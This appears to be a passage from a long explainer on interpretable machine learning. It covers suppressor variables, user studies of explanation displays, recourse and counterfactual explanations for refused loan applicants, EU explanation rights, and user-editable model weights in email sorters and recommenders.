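|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| 200 | 600 | 800 | 200 |
| 400 | 300 | 700 | 400 |
| 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

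Knowing which bowl the baker used doesn't help anyone guess how much flour is in it. The weight of −1 is still correct, because when two readings are equal, the one with the heavier bowl includes less flour. A reader would be wrong to conclude that heavy bowls generally hold less flour, or that switching to a lighter bowl would increase the prediction. Switching bowls changes x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, so the prediction stays the same.

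Contributions can mislead in the same way. The average reading is 750 g, the average bowl weighs 450 g and the average prediction is 300 g. For 200 g of flour in the heavy bowl, the reading contributes 800 − 750 = +50 g and the bowl contributes −(600 − 450) = −150 g, so the prediction is 100 g below the average. This arithmetic is right, but a list of reasons based on it would give the heavy bowl as the main reason for the low prediction, when the actual reason is that the baker put in little flour.

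*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical version, in which a blood marker has different normal levels in men and women. Suppose the normal level is 10 for women and 14 for men, a disease raises it by 3, and both sexes get the disease equally often. A good model subtracts 4 from the marker if the patient is a man. Someone who reads the weight of −4 by itself might think that men are at lower risk, when the weight only corrects for their higher normal level. The paper argues that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. This seems too strong, since anyone can follow the calculation, but the examples do show that it isn't safe to interpret one weight without the others.

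### An attempt to correct the weights

Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014, which Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe. Instead of reporting a feature's weight, it reports the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. For a linear model, this equals the covariance matrix of the features multiplied by the weights. In the flour example, the variance of x₁ is 32,500 and that of x₂ is 22,500, which is also the covariance between them. The results are

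x₁: 32,500 × 1 + 22,500 × (−1) = 10,000

x₂: 22,500 × 1 + 22,500 × (−1) = 0

The bowl now gets zero, which correctly reflects that its weight has no relationship with the amount of flour.

But the new numbers describe the data rather than how the model works. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) objects that they depend on the weights only through the predictions, so models with very different weights can get the same numbers. Suppose the baker also writes down the amount of flour from the recipe, and a second model repeats that figure. It makes the same predictions as the first model, so the scale's reading again gets 10,000, although the second model never uses the reading. If the scale were broken, a baker who relied on this number would worry about the second model needlessly.

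Wilming and colleagues also worked out mathematically what other popular methods do with a suppressor. They considered features whose noise is only partly shared. If c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise, the best weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

The suppressor therefore gets a weight of zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. Most of the methods studied gave the suppressor some importance whenever the noise was correlated, including permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that, for linear models, several methods designed for neural networks return the weights, so they have the same problem. Replacing a readable model's weights with a post-hoc explanation doesn't necessarily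 help.

Wilming and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a feature important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. That definition is sensible for a scientist who wants to learn which measurements are related to a disease, but less suitable for someone checking a prediction. If the baker shuffled the bowl weights, the predictions would be wrong, so permutation importance correctly shows that the model needs them. In the medical example, a patient whose sex was entered wrongly would also need to know that the model uses it. Wilming and colleagues' argument is mathematical, so it doesn't show how often people misread a suppressor.

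### Data scientists and planted faults

Professionals make mistakes with these displays too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for problems in a model that predicts whether somebody earns over $50,000. Six used an additive model with readable curves, like the one for pneumonia, and five used SHAP to explain an opaque model of similar accuracy. The researchers had planted four faults in the data and asked two further questions about the model's limits:

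| Problem | How it appeared | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age changed to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two features | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Weekly working hours grouped into blocks such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
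| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The two problems most people noticed were ones they could largely recognise from general experience. Most missed the faults in the data, even though changing people's ages produced a visible spike at 38. One user of the additive model saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

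Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and machine-learning practitioners, using the same data and models. People with the additive model answered questions about the displays more accurately than people with SHAP, and found the task less demanding. This is some evidence for explanations read from the model. But the two groups also saw different charts from different software, so better charts for SHAP might narrow the gap.

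Even so, few people in either group knew what the numbers meant. When asked to describe the score on the chart for a single prediction, 5.6% gave an accurate answer and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Many thought the score was the prediction itself or the person's true income category. For the charts that show the effect of one feature, such as the additive model's curves, 1.9% described the score accurately.

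The survey also tested whether people would notice charts that made no sense. About half the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real charts, and users of the additive model were more sceptical than users of SHAP. Yet few people in any group said they were suspicious, and participants were about as willing to put the model into use with rearranged charts as with real ones. Overall, about two-thirds thought it was ready for use. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model.

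Harsha Nori and Rich Caruana, who co-wrote the paper, helped develop the additive models, so they had little reason to look for poor results. Caruana's work on pneumonia shows what a reader can find in a curve, but the survey suggests most readers won't find it without help. The doctors who edited the pneumonia model had a tool, access to the researchers who built it, and medical knowledge to compare with the curves, whereas Kaur and colleagues' participants had a short tutorial and mostly didn't know the data.

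### Formulas and trees compared with a ranked list

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) ran two studies with 168 participants each. Participants in one study worked in schools and saw models that predict whether a student will fail. Those in the other worked in property and saw models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one opaque model, with or without SHAP explanations. For each model, they predicted its output for one student or house and then named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

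Readable models gave no significant advantage over opaque ones in either task, and participants found the readable models more confusing. People who saw the linear formula did well at naming the most important feature but relatively poorly at predicting the output. This fits the apartment experiments, where people could work with two weights but not with eight. The student data had 33 features and the house data had 20, so the formulas may have been even harder to calculate by hand.

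People who saw the tree did worst at naming the most important feature. As Sokol and Vogt noted, many chose the feature in the tree's top question. Others chose one from the bottom. They made these mistakes even though the instructions included the correct importance of each feature.

Everyone had this information about importance, including people with an opaque model and no SHAP explanation. The studies therefore compared a formula or tree plus a summary with the summary alone, and it isn't surprising that the summary was often enough. They don't show that people can understand an opaque model without any explanation. The question about importance was also ambiguous, because it asked about the whole model just after showing one student or house. Bell and colleagues report that some people answered for that case instead. Someone who chose a feature from the bottom of the tree may have been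 looking for the one that decided that prediction.

Participants reported being confused by about a third of the models they saw. In the school study, confused participants were considerably worse at predicting the model's output, except with the opaque model shown without SHAP. Bell and colleagues take this as support for information overload, but people who are better at such tasks may also find the displays less confusing, so simplifying a display might help less than the comparison suggests.

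## A refused loan: why a stated reason may not show a way to approval

Even a reader who understands a model's numbers perfectly may be unable to do anything with them. The applicant whom the lender refused on its scorecard has 65 points and needs 100. She is below average on all three features, so the lender could truthfully give any of them as a reason. They differ in how much they could help her:

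| | Points now | Maximum | Most she could gain | Total if she gained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20 | 75 | 55 | 120 |
| Length of history | 15 | 60 | 45 | 110 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 50 | 20 | 85 |

Even with no recent inquiries, she would be 15 points short. A longer credit history would be enough, but it would take years. Only lowering her utilisation, the share of her available credit that she has borrowed, could get her approved soon. If the lender compares her with the average applicant, which US rules allow, its letter will list her short history first, with no indication that lowering her utilisation could get her approved sooner.

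### What the letter leaves out

Suppose her credit limit is $10,000 and she owes $7,000. The letter mentions utilisation, so she pays off $2,000 and applies again. Her utilisation is now 50%, which raises her score by 20 points to 85, and the lender refuses her again. She needed to pay off a little over $4,000, which would have taken her below 30% and given her 105 points. To plan this, she would have needed to know the cut-off and the points for each range.

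Contributions explain a score, but a decision also depends on the cut-off. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of an applicant who learns that income and loan amount mattered most in a refusal. The applicant can't tell whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would fail.

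She also needs to know what else will change. A second card with a limit of $15,000 would lower her utilisation to 28% without her repaying anything, but applying for it would add an inquiry to her file. She would have only five points to spare, so if the inquiry lowered her score by more than that, the lender would refuse her again.

### How often a stated reason offers a way to approval

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose a measure of whether a feature offers recourse. It is the share of the possible changes to that feature that would get the person approved:

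responsiveness = reachable values that lead to approval / all reachable values

Someone first has to specify which feature values a person can reach. A person can't change their age at will, for example, and the number of late payments has to be a whole number. If changing one feature also changes another, the calculation includes both changes, so adding a year of credit history also adds a year to the person's age.

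In their toy case, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor has applied for credit:

| Feature | Reachable values | Values that lead to approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans, now 3 | 2, 1 or 0 | 2 or 0 | 2/3 |
| Guarantor, now none | one | one | 1 |
| Age, now 24 | none | none | 0 |

Oddly, the model approves this applicant with two loans or none, but not with one. The calculation treats every reachable value as equally likely, so a score of 2/3 doesn't mean a two-in-three chance of success in practice. The score of 1 also doesn't show whether anyone will agree to be the applicant's guarantor.

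On the scorecard, inquiries would score 0 for the refused applicant. Utilisation would score 1/2, since two of the four other ranges would get her approved. Unless somebody adds a time limit to the constraints, her history would also score above 0, even though she would have to wait years for it to change.

If every feature scores 0, the person may need to change several features together, or there may be nothing they can do. Cheon and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a model that uses only whether somebody is at least 60 and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings. The most accurate model for their invented data approves only people under 60 with enough savings, so it would refuse a 62-year-old however much they saved.

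A points card can make the same decisions. It could give 1 point for enough savings, subtract 1 for being 60 or over, and approve everyone with at least 1 point. A 62-year-old without savings has −1 point. A refusal letter could truthfully list the lack of savings as a reason, because savings would add a point. But the total would then be 0, and the lender would still refuse.

To find out how common such problems are, Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending datasets. For every refused applicant, they used SHAP or LIME to pick the top four features, as a lender might for its letter. They then checked whether changing any one of those features could get the person approved. The table shows the results for logistic regression, which is readable, and for XGBoost, which is opaque:

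| Model and dataset | No change leads to approval | Changing one feature is enough | SHAP names such a feature | LIME names such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, home-equity credit | 22.2% | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| Logistic regression, German credit | 7.4% | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Logistic regression, Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |
| XGBoost, home-equity credit | 53.1% | 25.3% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
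| XGBoost, German credit | 11.8% | 68.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| XGBoost, Give Me Some Credit | 11.5% | 76.0% | 56.7% | 58.2% |

All percentages are shares of refused applicants. The second column shows the most that any method could achieve by naming features that work on their own, because the remaining applicants could get approved only by changing two or more features.

With logistic regression on the home-equity data, SHAP identified a useful feature for 22.7% of refused applicants, a little over half of the 41.0% for whom one existed. On the German data it never did, although nearly three-quarters of applicants had one. For a linear model, SHAP and the weights give the same contributions when measured against the average, so a lender that reads its reasons directly from the weights would probably do about as badly. Cheon and colleagues didn't test this or the CFPB's other method, which compares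 applicants with people near the cut-off.

The opaque models did no better overall. With XGBoost, more than half of the refused home-equity applicants had no way to get approved. With random forests, the share was 31.3%, but it was only 0.2% in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, lower than with logistic regression. In these data, a readable model doesn't reliably offer people more recourse than an opaque one.

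Dropping features that nobody can change, such as age, before choosing the top four raised SHAP's figures to 29.7%, 34.9% and 66.9% with logistic regression, and to 20.4%, 32.7% and 69.4% with XGBoost. All six figures are still below what was possible. A feature that can be changed in principle may still make too little difference for a particular applicant, like the inquiries on the scorecard.

Cheon and colleagues use responsiveness scores to choose the features in their letters, so each one listed is a feature that the applicant could change, on its own, to get approved. They would send these letters only to people who have such a feature. A US lender couldn't list only these features, because it has to state the actual principal reasons for a refusal even if the applicant can do nothing about them. It could add the responsive features as a second list.

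The figures are also optimistic. Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, so some people will be unable to make some of the remaining ones. They also reduced the features to a few possible values. With the original values on Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost would have approved one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 only if that income fell by at least 581. It would have approved another applicant, who had borrowed 99% of their available credit, if they cut this to 66%, but not if they cut it to 55%.

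Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations for this model contained even one feature that the applicant could safely keep changing in the expected direction. Logistic regression avoids overshooting because each feature has a single weight, so a larger change in the right direction always helps more. A scorecard with ranges avoids it only if the points keep rising from one range to the next.

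### Working out recourse from the weights

These results show that a list of important features is a poor guide to recourse, but the weights themselves can be a very good one. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, use them to find the easiest set of changes that would reverse a decision. If the model approves everyone with a score of at least 0, the problem is to choose changes aⱼ that

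minimise cost(a), subject to Σ wⱼaⱼ ≥ −(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ)

The left-hand side is the number of points the changes add, and the right-hand side is the applicant's shortfall, which is 35 points on the scorecard. Features that the person can't change have aⱼ = 0. The others may take only realistic values, so the number of credit cards must be whole and a doctorate can't be given up. The cost measures how hard each change is.

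A card with 20 features and five ranges for each has about 95 trillion combinations, far too many to try one by one. Ustun and colleagues use an integer-programming solver, software that searches such combinations efficiently. In their experiments, it found the easiest changes or proved that none would work in less than a tenth of a second.

If the features can change independently, adding up the points is enough to show that someone has no recourse. Suppose the refused applicant can't reduce her debt and wants a loan within a year, too soon for her history to reach another range. She can gain points only on inquiries, which would add at most 20 of the 35 she needs. With an opaque model, the effect of a change may depend on all the other features, so there is usually no such shortcut.

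Ustun and colleagues present the results as a "flipset", a list of different ways to reverse the decision, from which the customer can choose. One of their models predicts whether credit-card customers will miss a payment. One refused customer's most recent payment was $0, and they had a zero balance in one of the last six months. They could have been approved if they had paid $790, had a zero balance in four of those months, or paid $515 and had a zero balance in two.

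The weights don't include the fact that an applicant can't get younger, or that paying $790 is hard for somebody with no savings. Someone has to supply those facts before the software can turn the weights into advice. This supports the claim that people can't act directly on a model's numbers, but it also shows that those numbers can be most of what a person needs.

The same calculation can help developers, who can run it for everyone the model refuses. Ustun and colleagues did this for 30,000 credit-card customers, using a series of models with fewer and fewer features. Accuracy hardly changed, but the simpler models left more people with no recourse. Among those who still had some, the median person had to move by at least 39 percentiles on some feature, up from 20.

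In this case, much of the problem came from a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. The researchers suggest recording only recent defaults instead. They don't claim that simpler models always offer less recourse, but a developer who shortens a model to make it readable should check whether people can change the features that remain.

The training data can matter as much as the choice of features. In another experiment, Ustun and colleagues left people under 35 out of the training data. Among the young adults the resulting model refused, the median person had to move by 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 when the data included everyone.

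### Counterfactual explanations and their assumptions

Each entry in a flipset is a counterfactual explanation. Under Fernández-Loría and colleagues' definition, such an explanation must contain nothing unnecessary, so changing only some of the listed inputs must not change the decision. If the refused applicant either lowered her utilisation to 50% or had no recent inquiries, she would have 85 points and still be refused. With both changes she would have 105 points and be approved, so the pair is a valid explanation.

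In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan compare counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what change would have led to approval, with the reasons that US lenders have to state. They see the stated reasons mainly as a justification for the refusal and the counterfactual as guidance for next time. These purposes can conflict, because an explanation that picks whatever is easiest to change could hide that the decision rested mainly on something the applicant can't change, such as race. She might blame herself for a refusal that she should have challenged.

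Counterfactual advice also assumes that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that uses income and time in the current job. An applicant told she needs to earn more might move to a better-paid job, but this resets her time in the job to zero and may lead to another refusal. If she waits for a raise instead, both features improve, so she may need a smaller raise than the explanation suggested.

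Finding the smallest change requires a common scale for different features. Developers usually base it on the spread of the data, so one lender might treat $5,000 of income as equal to a year in the job, while another uses $10,000. The two could then give the same person different advice. She cares about how much effort each change would take, which varies from person to person.

The advice may be bad for her in other ways. Staying in a job to build an employment record is a mistake if a new job offers much better health insurance. A lender could learn about such circumstances only by collecting far more personal information, which Barocas and colleagues consider a threat to the autonomy that explanations are meant to protect.

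Finally, the lender may replace its model before the applicant has finished following the advice, so Sandra Wachter and colleagues have proposed that it should have to honour a counterfactual as a promise. Even then, she may be approved at an interest rate she doesn't want. The lender chooses the target rate when it writes the explanation, and it might choose the one that earns it the most.

Publishing the whole scorecard would solve some of these problems. The applicant could see every feature, including those she must be careful not to change, and she knows better than the lender how hard each change would be for her. But Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders have an interest in keeping their models secret, and that offering many counterfactuals or an interactive tool would gradually reveal those models. Some applicants would also find a long scorecard overwhelming, so the lender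 might offer both the scorecard and a few suggested changes.

### A higher score without a better chance of repaying

Suppose the applicant borrows $4,500 from her brother and uses it to pay down her card. Her utilisation falls to 25% and her score rises to 105. According to the model, her chance of repaying rises from 86% to 96%. But she still owes $7,000 in total, so her real chance has probably barely changed. People with low utilisation repaid more often in the lender's data, but presumably most of them hadn't borrowed from relatives to pay down their cards.

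The weights show what would change the score, but a model trained only to predict can't show whether the same change would cause somebody to become more likely to repay. One of the flipsets that Ustun and colleagues print, for a 28-year-old, includes an increase in utilisation from 35.89% to 36.63%. The arithmetic is correct for that model, but hardly anybody would expect slightly more borrowing to make a person more likely to repay.

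*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) shows how readable models can make this mistake. Zapata Gonzalez simulated a factory in which batch size affects both the number of workers and the amount of energy used, but the number of workers has no effect on energy use. Several kinds of model were trained to predict energy use from all the recorded features. They gave the number of workers substantial importance because it was correlated with energy use. An additive model displayed this as a clear curve, and a manager who read it might try to save energy by cutting staff.

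He also trained models that follow a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Each variable that has causes has its own model, which predicts it from its direct causes alone. To predict the effect of a change, the computer passes the change along the arrows, so changing the batch size also changes whatever depends on it. With the ordinary models, only the batch size changes and everything else stays as recorded.

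Zapata Gonzalez tested both kinds on new batches and on the question of how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. The errors are percentages of the true energy use:

| Readable model | Error on new batches | Error after changing batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Additive curves, all features | 0.22% | 10.2% |
| Additive curves, causal graph | 0.15% | 0.41% |
| Learned formula, all features | 0.75% | 42.4% |
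| Learned formula, causal graph | 0.14% | 0.34% |

The ordinary models predicted new batches almost perfectly, so the manager would not have discovered the problem from an accuracy test. Such a test would not have revealed the problem with the asthma curve in the pneumonia model either.

This test favours the causal models, because Zapata Gonzalez gave them the correct graph. On four other simulated datasets, also with correct graphs, they predicted the effects of changes only slightly better than ordinary models did. Their errors were 104–109%, compared with 112–116% for the ordinary models, so neither kind was accurate. He didn't test what happens when the graph is wrong, and a lender can't be sure how debt, income and repayment affect one another.

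An applicant who only wants the loan may not care whether her chance of repaying has improved, but if the lender approves her because of a change that helped only her score, she could end up with a loan she can't repay. Advice based on what causes people to repay would be better for both her and the lender, though it requires evidence that the weights don't contain.

### What European law requires

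An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit insufficient. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, a Vienna court held that the customer was entitled to several pieces of information, including the mathematical formula behind the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union then had to decide what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires in such cases.

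The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of February 2025, in case C-203/22, requires an explanation that lets the customer understand and challenge the decision. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm alone is not enough. *Why Algorithmic Transparency Matters* (cbuctok, 2025) quotes the passage in which the Court also rejects "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step.

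The Court of Justice of the European Union suggests that one suitable way to explain a decision could be to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. A lender might tell the refused applicant, "with utilisation below 30%, we would have approved you". US rules don't require anything so specific. Even under the Court's approach, the lender doesn't have to choose a change that the applicant can make.

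A company also can't refuse an explanation just because its model is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The judgment still allows a lender to show people its numbers. A short scorecard with the applicant's own points, the cut-off and a sentence on how to read them would probably meet the Court's standard, but the log-odds formula alone would not.

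Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* describes it, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

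Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The original exceptions to that date, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), do not include Article 86. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that this delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the general date still stood after the amendment.

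The right may be hard to use before December 2027, because the delayed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Those sections also require developers to give their customers instructions, which a lender that bought its model may need to explain a decision. Once these rules apply, an applicant should find it easier to get an explanation. But the lender could still cite her short credit history as a main element of its decision without mentioning that she could get approved by paying off $4,000 of debt.

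## A message sorter whose word weights users can change

A refused loan applicant can change only the facts that go into her score, because the lender won't let her change the points. People who sort their own email can also change the model's weights, because the model works for them alone and they decide which folder is right. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a message sorter that lists the words it sorts by and lets users change how much each one counts. In an experiment, people adjusted the weights successfully with almost no training, which is strong evidence against any general claim that a model's own numbers are useless to its users.

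### Adding up the evidence from words

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a method that compares how often each word occurs in the messages already in each folder. With one folder for hockey and one for baseball, the log-odds that a new message is about hockey are

ln(H / B) + Σ f · ln(h / b)

H and B are the numbers of messages in the hockey and baseball folders. For each word, f is how often it occurs in the new message, and h and b are its probabilities in hockey and baseball messages. Each occurrence of a word therefore adds the same weight, ln(h / b). The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent, so "Stanley" and "Cup" each add their full weight even though they usually appear together in hockey messages.

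To estimate a word's probability in a folder, the program counts how often it occurs there, adds a small number (usually 1), and divides by the total for all the words it uses:

probability = (added + counted) / (total added + total counted)

Without the added number, a word that had never appeared in the hockey folder would have a probability of zero there. One such word would rule out hockey, whatever else the message contained.

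Suppose the total is 100 for each folder, and a new message contains "Canadian" and "stadium" once each:

| | Probability in hockey | Probability in baseball | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canadian" | (1 + 9) / 100 = 0.10 | (1 + 4) / 100 = 0.05 | ln 2 = +0.69 |
| "stadium" | (1 + 3) / 100 = 0.04 | (1 + 11) / 100 = 0.12 | ln ⅓ = −1.10 |

If the folders are equally large, the log-odds of hockey are −0.41. This gives a 40% chance of hockey, so the program predicts baseball. If the hockey folder held twice as many messages as the baseball folder, its size would add 0.69 to the log-odds. The chance of hockey would then be 57%, and the program would predict hockey.

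### From a dragged bar to a new parameter

EluciDebug shows two bars for each word, one per folder. The height of each bar represents the word's probability in that folder. When a user drags a bar up, the program increases the added number for that word and folder, as if the word had occurred there more often.

Suppose the user thinks "Canadian" should count more towards hockey and drags its bar until the added number is 11 instead of 1. The word's probability in hockey becomes (11 + 9) / 110 = 0.18, and its weight rises from 0.69 to 1.29. Unlike on a scorecard, changing one word also slightly changes the others. The total has grown to 110, so the probability of "stadium" in hockey falls and its weight goes from −1.10 to −1.19. The log-odds are now +0.10, a 52% chance of hockey, so the message moves to the hockey folder.

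The program keeps the ratio of added to counted occurrences constant, so when the count for "Canadian" doubles from 9 to 18, the added number rises from 11 to 22. If it stayed at 11, it would matter less and less as the folder filled up.

Users can also add words to the list or remove them. After each change, arrows show which numbers rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just changed. Users can undo any number of changes to the words. For each message, a separate read-only panel shows the words that affected the prediction, with more influential words in larger type, and a chart of the folder sizes.

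### What people did with it

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, in which they could only sort messages into folders by hand. Everyone started with five hockey messages, five baseball messages and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The averages were:

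| | Sorting only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted by hand | 182 | 47 |
| Words added | – | 34.5 |
| Words removed | – | 8.2 |
| Changes to a word's importance | – | 18.3 |
| Accuracy (F1), using the program's current words | 0.77 | **0.85** |
| Accuracy (F1), using every word in the sorted messages | **0.94** | 0.87 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 10.4 | **15.8** |
| Helpfulness, on a six-point scale | 4.3 | **4.8** |

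In the program as people used it, those with word controls ended up with better models than people without them, and each of their actions improved F1 about twice as much. They removed most of the ten words EluciDebug had chosen at the start. Responses to a workload questionnaire gave no evidence that they had to work harder.

However, the sorting-only group had the better models when the researchers retrained each one on every word in the messages that person had sorted. This second comparison ignored all changes to word weights, so it mostly shows that training on 182 sorted messages works better than training on 47. It doesn't show how well changing word weights would work with that many sorted messages. But the word controls may have discouraged people from sorting, since three people with EluciDebug sorted no messages, while everyone in the other group sorted at least 56.

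Changing the weights is therefore most useful when examples are scarce. Kulesza and colleagues imagine an engineer who wants a folder for her office sports pool. The hockey season may be over before she has enough messages to train a model, but she can name some useful words on the first day.

To test understanding, the researchers gave people three short messages about swimming and tennis and asked how a model trained on them would sort twelve others, and why. Both groups did well when the answer depended on an obvious word. When it depended on less obvious words, the EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group 2.8. But the EluciDebug group could see a chart of the new model's words during the test. Their higher score shows that they could read such a chart, but it may not show that they would understand the model without it.

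Most people in both groups got every question about folder size wrong, although EluciDebug displayed the folder sizes with each explanation. Perhaps they paid less attention to a chart they couldn't adjust, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Why these weights were usable

Several things probably helped. Anyone who follows hockey can judge whether "Stanley" is a good clue, whereas a patient can't judge the weight on a measurement of cell nuclei. Users saw immediately what a change did and could undo it. They also had the authority to change the model, since it sorted messages only for them. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, participants could see that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom but couldn't lower that figure.

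Kulesza and colleagues compared the complete program with a version that had neither explanations nor word controls, so they can't say which of these features mattered most. They expect explanations alone would frustrate people, who would see what was wrong but couldn't correct it.

The doctors who edited risk curves worked under some of the same conditions, though a bad edit could harm patients. A birdwatcher who corrects a concept score has less power, because the correction affects only one photograph.

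### Music and shopping recommendations

Recommender systems also let people change weights, and the user's taste again decides what counts as a good result. TasteWeights suggests bands based on what a user and their friends like on Facebook. It scores each band by adding up the weights of the friends who like it. Each friend's weight initially depends on how similar their taste is to the user's. If friends with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 like one band, it scores 0.9 and ranks above a second band liked only by a friend with a weight of 0.8. A user who distrusts the first friend's taste can lower that friend's weight from 0.5 to 0.2. The first band then scores 0.6 and ranks below the second.

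*TasteWeights* (Bostandjiev, O'Donovan and Höllerer, 2012) gave users sliders that changed the recommendations in real time. The full version also drew on Wikipedia and Twitter, and users could choose how much each source counted. In a study with 32 people, explanation and interaction increased satisfaction and the relevance of the recommendations.

A larger experiment separated the effect of changing weights from the effect of seeing the explanation. In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 267 people to adjust the weights of their friends, the weights of the bands they liked, or nothing. Some then saw only a list of recommendations, while others saw a graph linking each recommendation to friends and bands. Adjusting weights and seeing the graph each made participants feel they understood the system better. Those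 who felt they understood it better also felt more in control, and those who felt more in control rated the recommendations higher and were more satisfied.

Participants in this experiment set the weights before they saw any recommendations, so people can value control even without immediate feedback. The EluciDebug test came closer to measuring whether people could predict what a model would do, which is different from feeling that they understand it.

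Users may not need to see the weights they change. *Interactive Explanations in Mobile Shopping Recommender Systems*, by Lamche, Adıgüzel and Wörndl, describes a clothing app that explains, for example, that it chose a dress mainly because the user likes red. If the user taps the explanation and selects blue and green instead, the app changes the weight on red from 1 to 0 and gives blue and green 0.5 each. Users rated this version above an earlier one for transparency and for the ability to correct mistakes, but it also had more personal explanations, so the higher ratings may not come from the editing alone.

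### Correcting an opaque model through its explanations

Users can correct some opaque models in a similar way. Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020) tested this in *LIMEADE* with a website that recommends computer-science papers. The site's neural network represents each paper as a long list of numbers that people can't interpret. A separate linear model approximates the network and supplies four terms, such as "agents", to explain each recommendation. The terms come with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

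When a user clicks thumbs-up on "agents", the software finds the 100 papers in which the term is most prominent and averages their lists of numbers. It adds this average to the training data as if it were a paper the user had liked, then retrains the recommender. It uses this indirect method because the network has no single weight for "agents" that it could raise.

All 21 people in a study felt more in control with this system than with one that gave no explanations and only let them rate papers, and 17 trusted it more. They then rated recommendations from both systems without knowing which was which. The ratings slightly favoured the system without explanations, but the difference wasn't significant. People can therefore feel more in control without getting better recommendations.

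Data from 30 feeds on the public website were more encouraging. When the recommender had two rated papers to learn from, using people's clicks on terms improved its ranking of papers from 0.884 to 0.899, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With ten, the ranking improved from 0.908 to 0.913. The overall improvement was significant, though none of the individual differences was. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated advice to image classifiers about which part of a picture mattered. The advice helped classifiers trained on two pictures but made no significant difference after ten. As with EluciDebug, such corrections seem most useful when there are few examples.

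These results show that users can also correct models that aren't inherently interpretable. But the effect of a correction is easier to predict in an inherently interpretable model. In the hockey example, anyone can calculate what dragging the bar does, whereas the network's response to an invented paper depends on how it retrains. Four participants thought that clicking on a term changed the recommendations too much.

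Lee and colleagues also found that a good explanation may give users little to correct. The terms that contribute most tend to be the same for many papers, and one user complained of running out of new terms to click after a few minutes. The system therefore includes some less important terms, which gives users more to adjust but makes the explanations less faithful.

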